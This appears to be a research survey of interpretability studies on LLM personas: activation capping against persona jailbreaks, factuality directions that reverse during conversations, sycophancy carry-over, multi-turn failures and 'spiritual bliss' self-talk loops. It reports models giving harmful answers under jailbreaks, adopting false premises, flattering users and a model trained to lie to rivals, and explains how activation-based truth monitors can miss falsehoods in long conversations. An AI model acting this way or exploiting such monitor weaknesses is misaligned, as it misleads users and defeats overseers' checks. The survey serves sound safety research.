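Steering every reply towards the Assistant end would also alter the many replies that need no correction. Lu and colleagues therefore developed activation capping, which acts only when the projection falls below a threshold:

h ← h − v · min(⟨h, v⟩ − τ, 0)

Here h is the activation, v is the Assistant Axis scaled to length 1, ⟨h, v⟩ is the projection of h onto v, and τ is the threshold. If the projection is above τ, the minimum is zero and h doesn't change. If it is below τ, the formula adds just enough of v to raise the projection to τ.

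Suppose that activations had only two numbers, v were (0.6, 0.8) and τ were 3. Take the activation (3, −1):

- Its projection is 0.6 × 3 + 0.8 × (−1) = 1.
- The minimum of 1 − 3 and 0 is −2.
- The new activation is (3, −1) + 2 × (0.6, 0.8) = (4.2, 0.6), which has a projection of 3.

The activation (3, 4) has a projection of 5, so capping does not change it. In both cases, capping preserves the part of the activation at right angles to v, and therefore any information that does not lie along the axis.

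This cap is a minimum, despite its name. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Realistic Scenarios Through Representation Engineering* (2026), which applies similar operations to a model's written reasoning, uses "floor" for a minimum and "cap" only for a maximum.

Lu and colleagues got useful effects only by capping several layers at once. The best settings covered 8 of Qwen's 64 layers and 16 of Llama's 80, all in the middle or later part of the network. They set the threshold τ at the 25th percentile of the projections in their role-playing data. This was close to the average for the Assistant's own responses, so the cap probably also affects quite a few ordinary replies.

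Capping reduced harmful answers to the persona-based jailbreaks by nearly 60%, with no overall loss on four benchmarks of instruction-following, general knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence. Anthropic gives the reduction as roughly 50% in its summary of the work. Many jailbreaks still worked. For example, a 60% reduction would lower a jailbreak's success rate from 80% to 32%.

Lu and colleagues also replayed their case studies with capping, keeping the user messages the same. Qwen hedged about AI consciousness and encouraged the isolated user to connect with other people, and Llama recognised the suicidal user's distress. However, the user's later messages still responded to the original, uncapped replies. A real user who got a more careful answer early on might have replied differently.

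There are two reasons for caution about the claim that capping doesn't harm the model's abilities. Lu and colleagues picked the best settings out of many by their results on the same jailbreaks and benchmarks, so part of the advantage may be luck. The benchmarks could also miss damage to abilities they don't test. *How Far Can You Steer?* (2026) studied a related method that adds a direction to the activations, and found that steering could damage other abilities even when losses on selected benchmarks stayed within a set limit. None of the four benchmarks used for capping measures how well a model plays a character. Capped Qwen would still take on the broker's role, but a writing tool also has to portray the character well. If capping holds Marta close to the Assistant end, the model may keep her name but drop her bad temper.

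### What a single axis leaves out

The Assistant Axis came from English text and does not carry over fully to other languages. Yoo, Rozen and Harris (2026), in *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space*, extracted a separate axis from Qwen 3 32B in each of 31 languages, using 30 of the roles and 50 of the questions. Their English axis had a cosine similarity of 0.964 with the published one, so the original result does not depend on the full list of roles. Similarity to the English axis ranged from 0.911 for Spanish to 0.378 for Swahili, and was generally lower for languages with less text on the web. Two separate extractions in Swahili had a similarity of 0.886 with each other, so random error explains only a small part of the gap.

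On average, the default persona lay above Lu and colleagues' capping threshold in English but below it in all 30 other languages, so capping would alter, for example, a Swahili speaker's conversation even when the model was behaving normally. Yoo and colleagues also steered the model during a persona-based jailbreak in nine languages. Steering away from the Assistant end along a language's own axis produced 2.1 percentage points more harmful answers than steering along the English one. The difference is small, so the English axis still captures much of what matters in other languages. A model translated the roles and questions, and no native speakers checked the translations, which could account for some of the gap in languages with little text.

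A single number also can't show what a persona consists of. *Many Are My Names* (Danilov, Nourbakhsh and colleagues, 2026) breaks activations down with a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites each activation as a sum of a few directions from a long learned list. These directions, called features, often correspond to recognisable ideas. The paper compares Gemma 3 4B as the default Assistant, as one of four assigned characters (a janitor, an English teacher, a factory robot and a dog), and as the author of a story.

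The assigned characters kept many of the Assistant's features. One feature that makes the model validate the user's feelings was active in at least 99.5% of replies, whether the model was answering as itself or as the dog. Characters in stories largely lacked such features. This suggests that an assigned persona adds to the Assistant persona rather than replacing it, which would help explain why agents that lost their description of Paul mostly answered as Claude.

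Danilov and colleagues also found features that distinguish playing a character from describing one. One feature was active in 45% to 100% of role-play replies, depending on the character, but in only 4.3% of default replies. When the user expressed stress, it was active in 23% of default replies, and some default replies became theatrical, with stage directions. Danilov and colleagues link this to drift along the Assistant Axis. In multi-turn conversations, Gemma entered this state at once, while Llama 3.1 8B drifted into it gradually. Earlier turns may therefore matter more in some models than in others.

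Different directions can also affect the same behaviour. *Playing Devil's Advocate* (2026) compared vectors for roles such as sceptic with a direction extracted for sycophancy. The role vectors changed sycophancy about as effectively as the sycophancy direction did, although they were nearly at right angles to it, with cosine similarities below 0.17. A monitor that tracked only one of these directions could miss a change along another. Lu and colleagues say that some aspects of the Assistant persona may not lie along any straight line in the activations, or may exist only in the weights.

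Projections can also differ from people's impressions. In *Surfacing Neural Activations Over Multi-Turn Conversation Improves User Calibration* (2026), people chatted with a model while a display showed its scores for several traits. One participant ignored the display and gave the model the highest possible rating for empathy, although its empathy score was negative on every turn. Replies that sounded supportive on the surface may have misled the participant, or the empathy direction may not match what people mean by empathy.

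Lu and colleagues tested three models that were well behind the frontier even in January 2026. All three were dense models, which use all their weights for every token, and none reasoned before answering, since Lu and colleagues switched off Qwen's thinking mode. In later studies, Yoo and colleagues recovered the axis in the same three models, Danilov and colleagues found related structure in two smaller ones, and Zeng and colleagues extracted persona vectors from gpt-oss-20b, which does reason. None of these studies repeats the conversation experiment on a larger or more recent model. *ContextEcho* shows that newer models drift too, but only the developers of closed models can read their activations to check whether that drift follows an Assistant Axis.

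## How a conversation's framing changes what the model treats as true

A false premise can enter a conversation through accommodation, without anyone asserting it. The transcript doesn't show whether the model then represents the premise as true, but the activations might, because researchers have found directions in them that separate true statements from false ones. *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* (Lampinen, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that such a direction can reverse for statements about the subject under discussion. While a model discusses Marta's port without tides, "the tides stopped in 1911" may therefore not stay on the false side of that direction.

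### Fitting a factuality direction

Lampinen and colleagues worked mainly with Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google. They had a language model write yes/no questions, then rewrite each one to have the opposite answer, so that "yes" was correct as often as "no". Some questions were generic, such as whether sound can travel through a vacuum. Others were about the topic of a particular conversation, such as "Do you experience qualia?" (subjective experiences).

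They presented each question twice, once followed by "Yes" and once by "No", and recorded the activations at the answer token. This shows how the model represents both answers, including the one it would not have given. They then trained a logistic regression, a simple classifier, on 90% of the generic questions to tell factual from non-factual answers, and kept the rest for testing. The classifier's weights define the factuality direction.

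A direction found this way might track the expected answer rather than the factual one. The two are usually the same, because post-training encourages models to answer correctly. Lampinen and colleagues separated them with a three-turn conversation in which the user declares that it is "opposite day" and the model gives wrong answers to two questions. After this conversation, Gemma answered only 11.8% of general factual questions correctly, compared with 99.0% in an empty context. False answers also now scored as more factual than true ones along the direction.

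Lampinen and colleagues therefore added opposite-day versions of the generic questions to the training set, still labelled by the real facts. A direction that tracked the expected answer would misclassify these examples, so the regression had to fit one that worked in both settings. They used the new direction for their main experiments.

To summarise the results, they computed a factuality margin. Let φ(q, a) be the classifier's log odds that answer *a* to question *q* is factual, a⁺ the factual answer and a⁻ the other one. Then

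margin = Σ [φ(q, a⁺) − φ(q, a⁻)]

where the sum runs over all the questions. The invented example below uses two questions about chakras, which are centres of spiritual energy in Indian tradition.

| Question and factual answer | φ(q, a⁺), φ(q, a⁻) before the conversation | Difference | φ(q, a⁺), φ(q, a⁻) after it | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Can an X-ray show a chakra? (No) | 3, −2 | 5 | −1, 3 | −4 |
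| Did the idea of chakras come from India? (Yes) | 2, −1 | 3 | 1, 0 | 1 |
| **Margin** | | **8** | | **−3** |

The margin becomes negative even though the classifier still ranks the answers to the second question correctly. A negative margin therefore means that the direction is wrong overall, but the classifier may still rank the answers to some questions correctly.

### What reverses and what stays put

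Lampinen and colleagues replayed two conversations to Gemma as though it had taken part. One was a published conversation with another model about whether that model was conscious. The other was a script written by a language model, in which the assistant describes the power of chakras and ends up calling itself a god. In both, the margin for questions about the conversation's subject became negative, while the margin for generic questions stayed roughly the same. The percentage of questions Gemma answered correctly changed in a similar way.

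| Questions | Empty context | After consciousness conversation | After chakra conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| General facts | 99.0 | 95.0 | 95.0 |
| The model's identity | 90.0 | 86.7 | 63.3 |
| Consciousness | 86.4 | 36.4 | not tested |
| Chakras | 77.8 | not tested | 0 |

The chakra results are the clearer evidence, because whether a model is conscious is disputed. Lampinen and colleagues chose which layer to read partly by how well it separated generic questions after these same conversations, which biases the results towards stability on generic facts. But the subject questions had lower margins than the generic ones at every layer where factuality was readable.

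Several variations help to show what causes the reversal:

- **A live conversation.** When the researchers held the consciousness conversation with Gemma itself, its representations changed in much the same way as in the replay.
- **Fiction.** A story about a civilisation inside the Sun had almost no effect. A story about a language model that becomes conscious had somewhat more, but still much less than the conversations.
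- **An argument.** In a script where two language models argue over whether they are conscious, the representation swung back and forth with the side that was speaking.
- **A correction.** After the chakra conversation, the researchers added a turn in which the user asks for a review and the model criticises its earlier answers. The margin for chakra questions moved well back towards the factual side but did not become positive.

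The reversal was weaker in the 12-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3, and the 4-billion version showed little change. Qwen3 14B also showed the reversal on opposite day. Lampinen and colleagues could not test Qwen3 14B on the consciousness conversation, because it answered only 52.2% of those questions correctly even in an empty context.

They also steered the model along a direction fitted at the token before the answer, where an intervention can still affect what the model says. In an empty context, this made the model more likely to answer "yes" to questions about chakras, but after the chakra conversation it made the model more likely to answer "no". For the consciousness questions, steering had a similar effect before and after the conversation. Because this direction was fitted at a different token, the experiment doesn't show that the factuality direction used to calculate the margin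 affects the model's answers.

### Changed answers after debate and reading

More ordinary conversations can also change a model's answers. In *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025) asked models for their position on a question, gave them a task, and then asked again. In the debate and persuasion tasks, another model argued with them for up to ten rounds about moral dilemmas or whether to answer a risky request. In the reading and research tasks, models read political texts or looked up material themselves, then answered 51 political survey questions. The table gives the percentage of stated positions that changed. The persuasion column is for attempts that relied on supplying information.

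| Model | Debate | Persuasion | Reading | Research |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 54.7 | 72.7 | 13.5 | 1.7 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 24.9 | 27.2 | 18.4 | 10.6 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 44.4 | 37.8 | 12.2 | 10.1 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 24.4 | 24.4 | 6.7 | 5.3 |
| Grok 4 | not tested | not tested | 27.2 | 10.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | not tested | not tested | 13.0 | 9.5 |

Geng and colleagues also measured behaviour by giving models tasks in which the choice of action implied a position. GPT-5's behaviour changed in 40.6% of cases after a debate. Stated positions and behaviour did not always change by the same amount, so a model's stated position may change without its behaviour changing, or the reverse.

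Geng and colleagues tested what in the texts changed the models' positions by replacing the sentences most relevant to each survey question with a placeholder. In a small test on selected conservative texts, 90% of Grok 4's positions changed with or without the 200 most relevant sentences. The researchers concluded that the broad framing of a text matters more than specific information. But the ten most relevant sentences on their own still changed 76.7% of positions, so specific content also had a large effect.

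Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026) tested one possible explanation, that models say what they expect the user to like, in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* They gave four recent models from OpenAI and Anthropic exam questions that each had already answered correctly, along with a claim that a particular wrong answer was right. The models adopted the wrong answer more often when the claim came from an apparently reliable source than when it came from the user. Whether the user or only a private grader would see the answer made little difference.

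Some models changed their answers more readily than others. In a test with both correct and incorrect suggestions, Claude Sonnet 5 adopted the user's suggestion 78% of the time and a trusted source's 98% of the time. For Claude Opus 5, the rates were 21% and 27%. In two smaller open models, Shapira and colleagues zeroed 1,000 weights that supported agreement with the user. The models then also made less use of reliable sources, even when those sources were right. A model that resists a false framing may therefore also resist a valid correction.

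### Role, belief or the wrong direction

Lampinen and colleagues interpret the reversals as role-play, in which the representation changes to fit the part the model is playing. Their best evidence is the two-sided argument, where the representation changes with each speaker, as a belief hardly would. The weak effect of stories also fits this interpretation, because telling a story about a conscious model is different from claiming to be one.

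The replayed scripts are weaker evidence because a model processes its own earlier replies and someone else's script as the same kind of text. Both should therefore have similar effects, whether the model is inferring a role or updating on claims. Role-play also doesn't easily explain the results on reading, where models changed their political positions without having argued for anything.

Giving the model a role does not seem to be enough to cause a reversal either. Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026), in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, had Llama 3.3 70B play historical figures such as Darwin. They tested false statements that the figure would have accepted, such as that a luminiferous aether carries light. They scored how true the model represented each statement to be, on a scale where 0 is typical of false statements and 1 of true ones. Describing the figure in the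 system prompt, or supplying up to 32 biographical questions and answers, changed what the model said but hardly changed these scores.

Training a model on 300 in-character answers raised the scores by only 0.05, but training on bad medical advice, which made the model malicious on other subjects too, raised the scores of some false statements about historical atrocities by 0.28. So changes to the weights can shift what a model represents as true, while most forms of role-play shift it very little.

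It is also possible that the factuality direction never measured truth. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) uses a game to show how this can happen. A model knows a secret bit, 0 or 1, and has to report it truthfully to an ally and falsely to a rival. With an ally, the true bit and the required answer are always the same, so a classifier trained only on those conversations could be tracking either one.

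Jayabahu measured the classifiers by AUROC, the probability that a classifier scores a random example of one kind above a random example of the other. A score of 1 is perfect, 0.5 is chance, and 0 is a fully reversed ranking. In a version of Gemma 2 9B that had learned to lie to every rival, the classifier trained on conversations with allies scored 0.006 on conversations with rivals. One trained on both kinds scored 1.000 on the same activations. A reversal therefore doesn't show that a model no longer represents the truth. However, the prompt stated the bit, so the successful classifier may only have been detecting a copy of it.

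The opposite-day examples serve the same purpose as Jayabahu's rivals, but the factuality direction still reversed in longer conversations. Von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) had more success with similar training in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*. They tested classifiers on models playing 15 characters who reject established facts, such as a flat-earther and a medieval physician, and scored true and false answers under the same persona prompt. Earlier classifiers' scores ranged from 0.325 to 0.901 on Llama 3.3 70B, and many of these classifiers partly tracked whether an answer followed instructions or was likely in context.

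Von Klinski and colleagues trained a new classifier on simple facts and on questions where the system prompt required the wrong answer. It scored 0.976 on Llama and at least 0.900 on Gemma 3 27B, the model that Lampinen and colleagues used. But each character came from a short prompt and answered a single question. The conversations about consciousness and chakras also contained the model's supposed earlier claims on the subject, which may be why they had a stronger effect. Running the new classifier on those conversations would test this.

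The factuality direction may represent what is true according to the current speaker. This would explain why it swings in the two-sided argument but stays stable for generic facts, which neither side disputes. It would also fit the role-play results, since the direction wouldn't be measuring truth about the world. It is still unclear whether another direction tracks the real facts throughout a conversation.

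In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) give some reason to think that a single classifier could recognize truth across different framings. They found that classifiers trained on truths within fiction, such as that Frodo carried the ring to Mordor, also worked on facts about the real world. Classifiers trained on ordinary facts did little better than chance when a model changed its answer to agree with a user, but one trained on all these kinds of truth together did well on all of them. Steering the model along the general truth direction made its answers slightly worse, so a model may have a general representation of truth without using it to choose an answer.

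Earlier work suggests how accepting one premise could affect later statements. *Truth-value judgment in language models* (Schouten, Bloem and colleagues, 2024) used pairs such as "Four children are playing in some water" and "The children are wet". The results suggest that moving a premise along a truth direction also shifts statements that depend on it along that direction. Some sensitivity to context is therefore part of drawing correct inferences, although irrelevant sentences also affected the scores. *How Context Shapes Truth* (Adarsh, Maistro and Lioma, 2026) found that context rotated a model's truth vectors further when it contradicted what the model had learned than when it agreed.

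This kind of updating seems to have limits. *Not All Answers Are Contextually Persuadable* (2026) reports that when a prompt repeats the same assertion, the model's activations settle at a point that depends on the question. Repeating an assertion therefore doesn't have the same effect as continually adding new evidence.

### Monitors that read activations

Some safety monitors score each reply with an activation classifier and raise an alarm when the score crosses a threshold. If the direction reverses for claims about the conversation's subject, a monitor meant to detect falsehoods would pass the claims about chakras and flag the corrections. Testing the monitor on general facts would not reveal the fault, because their scores barely change. The monitor would be least reliable in conversations where the user and the model have reinforced each other's false claims.

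Fitting the direction with a different method doesn't necessarily help. Lampinen and colleagues tried a method that needs no labelled answers, and after long conversations it often did worse than chance, even on general facts.

Classifiers trained to detect something other than truth can also fail on long conversations. *Why2Speak* (2026) describes classifiers that read a model's decision about whether to intervene in a group conversation. One trained on three-line reconstructions performed near chance on complete conversations. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar problem in going from short to long inputs with monitors for requests to help with cyberattacks. New classifier designs dealt with the length, but the monitors also needed varied training data to work well across different kinds of input. Google has since deployed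 monitors informed by this work. Their success doesn't show that a monitor for truth would work, because the role a model is playing can change what it treats as true but not whether a request is for help with a cyberattack.

Retraining a classifier for each new context makes its readings harder to compare. Jayabahu found that, on one prompt, a retrained classifier scored 0.080 on conversations with rivals, while one trained earlier on a different prompt scored 0.986. Both classifiers had scored perfectly on conversations with allies. The activations were the same, so the apparent reversal came from the classifier. Jayabahu recommends reporting the scores of a fixed classifier alongside those of retrained ones, and training on deceptive examples as well as truthful ones where labelled examples exist. To monitor long conversations, developers would also need labelled answers about each conversation's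 subject, taken from several points in it.

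## How a model's own replies and its partner's style feed back into later turns

Gemma changed its answers about chakras and consciousness partly in response to earlier claims presented as its own. The same feedback occurs in every chat, because each reply becomes part of the context for the next. A tendency can therefore repeat itself, with one flattering reply making another more likely, and an early mistake can become a premise for later replies.

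A simple formula shows when a repeated tendency stays within bounds. If *x* is the strength of some trait in one reply, then

x in the next reply = b + r·x

where *b* is how much of the trait the model would show with no carry-over, and *r* is the share of the previous level that carries over. If *r* is between 0 and 1, the trait settles at b / (1 − r). With b = 1, it settles at 2 when r is 0.5 and at 10 when r is 0.9. Strong feedback can therefore multiply a small tendency tenfold and still level off. The trait keeps growing only if *r* is 1 or more.

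### How well one reply predicts the next

Simhi, Barez and colleagues (2026), in *Old Habits Die Hard*, measured carry-over for refusals, sycophancy and factual errors. They took questions from existing datasets and strung them into 20-turn conversations, ordered so that each question resembled the one before. Three open models with 8 to 20 billion parameters answered them. Simhi and colleagues marked whether each reply showed the behaviour, then added two probabilities:

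P(behaviour, given behaviour in the last reply) + P(no behaviour, given none in the last reply)

If earlier replies made no difference and the model refused with probability *p* every time, the two terms would be *p* and 1 − *p*, which sum to 1. On one set of harmful requests, the models refused 90% of the time after a refusal and 33% of the time after any other reply. They therefore followed one non-refusal with another 67% of the time, and the sum is 0.90 + 0.67 = 1.57. Subtracting 1 gives *r* = 0.57 in the formula above. The refusal rate then settles at 0.33 / (1 − 0.57), or 77%, and the effect of any single reply shrinks to 6% of its original size after five turns.

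However, the questions themselves could produce this result, since even a model with no memory would tend to refuse two similar requests in a row. Simhi and colleagues ran two further tests that bear on this. In one they shuffled the questions, and in the other they compared replies to the same question after different previous replies. The first two columns of sums below are averages over three models, and the last is for Llama 3.1 alone.

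| Behaviour | Similar questions in a row | Shuffled questions | Same question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal (SORRY-Bench) | 1.57 | 1.09 | 1.17 |
| Refusal (Do-Not-Answer) | 1.59 | 1.04 | 1.05 |
| Sycophancy, user unsure but right | 1.33 | 1.12 | 1.20 |
| Sycophancy, user confident but wrong | 1.14 | 1.06 | 1.13 |
| Factual errors (Natural Questions) | 1.13 | 1.00 | 1.03 |
| Factual errors (TriviaQA) | 1.12 | 1.01 | 1.03 |

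Simhi and colleagues conclude from the drop in carry-over in shuffled conversations that carry-over needs a coherent topic. We would also expect this drop if similar questions had caused most of the effect. With the question held fixed, carry-over is small, and about as strong for sycophancy as for refusal. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5, which answered only the sycophancy and factual questions, had sums between 0.99 and 1.40 when similar questions came in a row.

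Simhi and colleagues also describe the persistence as a "geometric trap". They averaged the activations for replies with and without a behaviour and measured the angle between the two averages. Across the 18 combinations of model and dataset, wider angles went with larger sums, with a correlation of 0.78. But shuffling the questions removed most of the carry-over and left the angles about the same. A wide angle therefore can't account for the carry-over by itself, and Simhi and colleagues say they have not shown causation.

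### When an early answer becomes a premise

In those conversations, no question depended on an earlier answer. Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, studied tasks in which the final answer depends on everything the user says. They split 600 complete instructions into pieces, covering six kinds of task that included writing code, querying databases and solving maths problems. A simulated user revealed at most one piece per turn. One maths problem began with the question "How long before Jay's ready for the snowball fight?" Later messages added that Jay makes 20 snowballs an hour, that he wants 60, and that 2 melt every 15 minutes.

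The right answer is five hours, because Jay gains only 12 snowballs an hour once melting is counted. A model that answers before the user mentions the melting will probably say three hours. That answer stays in the context, and the model has to discard it when the last piece of information arrives.

Laban and colleagues ran 15 models ten times on each instruction. Splitting the instruction over several turns lowered scores by 39% on average, and strong models lost about as much as weak ones. When the models got all the pieces in one message, as a list, they kept 95.1% of their original performance, so the rewording did not explain the drop. In a smaller test with two models, splitting an instruction into two pieces was enough to cause the problem.

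Laban and colleagues scored each model ten times on each instruction. They defined aptitude as the 90th percentile of those scores and unreliability as the gap between the 90th and 10th percentiles. Aptitude fell by 16%, while unreliability rose by 112%. The models could usually still do the task on a good run, but their results varied much more from one conversation to the next.

Several findings suggest early answers were part of the cause. On the code and maths tasks, conversations scored 30.9 on average when the model first attempted an answer in the opening fifth, and 64.4 when it first did so in the final fifth. The study did not control when the models answered, so the early attempts may have come on different kinds of problem. Later attempts also kept material from earlier ones. Correct programs were 27% longer at the end of a conversation that split up the instruction than when the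 model saw it all at once.

The clearest evidence comes from a variant in which the user restated every piece in one last message. GPT-4o scored 59.1 without this message, 76.6 with it, and 90.9 when given the same list with no conversation before it. The model had all the information in both of the last two cases, so the 14-point difference between them is due to the earlier conversation.

If anything, the scoring understates the loss. A split conversation gets the score of its best attempt, while a single message allows only one attempt, as Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2026) explain in the conference version of the paper. Newer models lose somewhat less accuracy. The Decoder's *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy* reports a repeat of the test in which the average loss fell from 39% to 33%, and some models lost only 10% to 20% on Python tasks. *TurnWise* (2026),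 which compares models with their own single-turn performance on chat tasks, also found that GPT-5 Chat did worse over several turns.

Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, attribute the loss of performance in multi-turn conversations to a misunderstanding between user and model, not to any loss of ability in the model. The small fall in aptitude supports this explanation. It is also compatible with feedback, because the model's later replies can build on a wrong guess about what the user wants. Training can at least partly fix the problem. Chen, Wu and Leskovec (2026), in *Found in Conversation*, trained models with 3 to 14 billion parameters to recover 92% to 100% of their single-turn performance.

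### Removing the model's replies

If a model's earlier replies cause its later errors, removing them should improve accuracy. In *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?*, Huang, Choshen and colleagues (2026) repeated the split maths problems but replaced each of the model's replies with a placeholder, leaving the user's messages unchanged. Accuracy partly recovered. In some of the problems the model now solved, it had previously invented a detail and carried it through to the final answer.

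Huang and colleagues then looked for the same problem in 150 real conversations with ChatGPT. They had GPT-5.2 write new replies within the logged conversations and used another model to judge whether each one wrongly reused something from an earlier reply. The second model flagged 14.3% of 729 replies. In one conversation from their collection, a user received code for one method of plotting data, then asked for a different method. The model switched methods but kept a setting meant for the old one, which introduced a bug.

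To check whether context length alone was responsible, Huang and colleagues replaced the earlier replies with unrelated text of the same length. The problem disappeared in all 96 flagged cases they retested. This shows that the content of the earlier replies matters, which the maths results support independently. But it is weaker evidence than it looks, because a model can't reuse a mistake from a reply that has been removed.

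The logged replies came from whatever model the user had been talking to, not from GPT-5.2, but GPT-5.2 seems to have responded as if it had written them. In one of the retests, it apologised for its "earlier replies", which were the filler text. A model apparently treats any text in the assistant's turns as its own, so a single lapse by another model, or a forged reply, could start the same loop.

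### Debates between two models

When two models talk, each adapts to the other, unlike the question lists and scripted simulated users discussed so far. In *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, Ko and Geiping had pairs of models debate 20 controversial topics, such as zoos and the four-day week, for 20 turns. One model supported a proposal and the other opposed it. The debaters were either copies of the same model (self-play) or different models (mixed play).

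Ko and Geiping turned each message into an embedding of 384 numbers and subtracted the average for its topic, so that what remained reflected how a model wrote more than what the debate was about. In self-play, the debates began close together and moved towards a different region for each model. They scored how distinct a model's final messages were as

separation(A) = mean of ‖a − b‖² / mean of ‖a − μ‖²

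Here *a* ranges over model A's final messages, μ is their average, and *b* ranges over the final messages of the nearest other model. Scores ran from 1.50 for Nemotron to 4.08 for Gemini Flash. Ko and Geiping take any score above 1 as a sign that a model has its own region.

But the score can't be below 1. Because μ is the average of A's messages, the top of the fraction splits into two parts:

mean of ‖a − b‖² = mean of ‖a − μ‖² + mean of ‖b − μ‖²

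Dividing by the spread of A's own messages gives a score of at least 1. Two models whose final messages had the same distribution would score 2. Four of the eight models scored below 2, which means another model's final messages were closer to that model's average message than its own were. The score also depends on which model's spread we divide by. Gemini Flash and GPT-4o mini are each other's nearest neighbours, but Gemini scores 4.08 and GPT-4o mini 2.05 because Gemini's final messages are less spread out.

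The silhouette score, another of their measures, gives a fairer picture. It compares how close a point is to its own group and to the nearest other group, and runs from −1 to 1. Grouping the final messages by model gave 0.066, which is above chance but close to zero, and grouping them by topic gave −0.032. So final messages from different models tend to fall in different places, but they overlap a great deal.

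### What "attractor" means here

In dynamical systems, an attractor is a set of states that a system approaches from many starting points and returns to after a small disturbance. Ko and Geiping mention something close to this in language models. When a model paraphrases a text and then keeps paraphrasing its own output, it settles into alternating between two versions.

The debates give less reason to use the word "attractor". If each model were drawn towards one place, debates on different topics should end up more alike than they began. That happened with three of the eight models, but with the other five the topics moved further apart. Ko and Geiping call the regions where debates end "attractor-like" and describe them as broad. Three repeats of selected debates ended in similar regions, as did debates in which neither copy of the model had a side to defend, which supports their description.

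Those repeats don't show that feedback was responsible. All the debates on a topic opened with the same message, so they necessarily started out alike. A model with a fixed writing style would move away from that opening and separate from other models even if its earlier replies had no influence on it. Twenty turns are also too few to tell whether a conversation has settled or is still changing slowly. A stronger test would be to disturb a self-play debate halfway through, for example by inserting several messages in another style, and check whether it returned to its earlier style.

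Mixed play comes closer to testing influence. Let s_A and s_B be the places where two models end up in self-play, and m the place where A ends up when it debates B. Ko and Geiping measured how far B had pulled A as

α = (m − s_A) · (s_B − s_A) / ‖s_B − s_A‖²

An α of 0 means that A stayed level with its own endpoint, and 1 means that it moved all the way to B's. GPT-4.1 nano moved most, with an average α of 0.665, and Claude Haiku 4.5 least, with 0.266. On average, the two debaters ended 23.6% closer together than in self-play, but this ranged from 68% closer for GPT-4o mini and GPT-4.1 nano to slightly further apart for Grok 4.1 and Gemini Flash. The models also moved a long way in directions unrelated to the line between their two endpoints.

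These figures would show some pull even if the models did not influence each other. A second self-play debate on the same topic would end in a slightly different place, and because s_A appears in both factors of the product, that variation makes α positive on average. The models' behaviour is better evidence of influence. A judge model scored every message for eight traits, and in self-play Haiku scored 0.331 for commenting on the conversation itself, against 0.116 for the next highest model. Other models did this more when they debated Haiku than when they debated themselves. Flattery spread in the same way from Gemini Flash Lite, GPT-4o mini and Qwen 3.5 to their partners. These are changes in style and manner, whereas the chatbots that Li and colleagues studied also picked up their partners' instructions.

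### The "spiritual bliss" conversations

The best-known example of a model talking to itself and regularly ending up in the same state comes from Anthropic's 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4, which describes its tests of the model. Two copies of Claude talked to each other with no task. According to *Primers • Claude 4*, 90% to 100% of these conversations reached what Anthropic named the "spiritual bliss" attractor state. Ko and Geiping summarise the usual course as philosophical exploration, then mutual gratitude, then symbolic messages with a very small vocabulary. In a transcript in *'Spiritual bliss' attractor state*, the copies exchange folded-hands emoji and stage directions such as "Perfect stillness". In a passage of the card quoted in Nautilus' *Why Are These AI Chatbots Blissing Out?*, Anthropic wrote that the pattern "emerged without intentional training for such behaviors".

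Ko and Geiping credit the writer Scott Alexander with the explanation that Claude leans slightly towards warmth and wonder, and that when copies of it talk to each other, each returns a slightly stronger version of what it receives. If every message were 10% more intense than the last, 30 messages would multiply the intensity by 17. This doesn't happen in an ordinary chat because the user has other things to talk about.

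A competing explanation from Ko and Geiping, who draw on work by nostalgebraist and by Lu and colleagues, puts more weight on training. They suggest that without a human partner, a model's character falls back to whatever training reinforced most. The preference would then have been strong from the start, and the conversation wouldn't need to amplify it. The last phase may also be what two polite assistants produce when they have run out of things to say and neither stops. The system card gives some support for this. In some conversations, the copies discussed consciousness and thanked each other profusely but then ended the exchange naturally, without the emoji or the silence.

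*Open-Ended Self-Interactions* describes a later experiment with 200 conversations of 30 turns for each of seven Claude models. The most common topic was consciousness for Sonnet 4 (about 72% of conversations) and Opus 4 (about 35%), performativity for Opus 4.6 (about 46%), and the conversation itself for Haiku 4.5 (about 50%). All seven were in the same kind of loop, so the loop can't have determined the topic. The loop may explain how one topic comes to dominate, with training determining which one.

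The Haiku result also agrees with Ko and Geiping's finding that Haiku comments on the conversation unusually often. One experiment used free conversation and the other used debates on public policy, so this looks like a stable trait of the model. The agreement between the two experiments is more convincing evidence of a model-specific tendency than the separation scores are.

### Sycophancy between people and models

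People can take part in these loops too. *PRISM-X* (2026) compared conversations that models had with people and with simulated users. For 505 participants whose conversations had at least three user messages, a model scored each message for sycophancy. The study then predicted each party's score from both parties' scores one turn earlier. Without a party's own earlier score, the model would seem to be causing the flattery of a user who was flattering throughout.

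When models talked with human users, more sycophancy from either side predicted more from the other on the next turn. This mutual reinforcement did not occur with simulated users. Simulated users were more sycophantic than the models from the start, while human users were less so. Simulated users also kept seeking a personal relationship at a high, steady rate however the model responded, and the model gradually withdrew.

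Experiments with simulated users, including the conversations in which Lu and colleagues saw models move away from the Assistant persona, may therefore miss this loop. In terms of the formula at the start, mutual reinforcement shows that some of each side's behaviour carries over to the other, but sycophancy will still level off if the carry-over is small enough. However, Ko and Geiping cite separate 2025 work by Liu and others in which models' accuracy losses from sycophancy compounded over several turns.

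### When feedback holds a persona in place

The same loop can protect a persona. Earlier in-character replies helped keep later ones in character, both for Llama 3 70B's required style and for the agent called Paul. A model is also somewhat more likely to refuse a harmful request if it has just refused one, and somewhat less likely if it has just complied with one.

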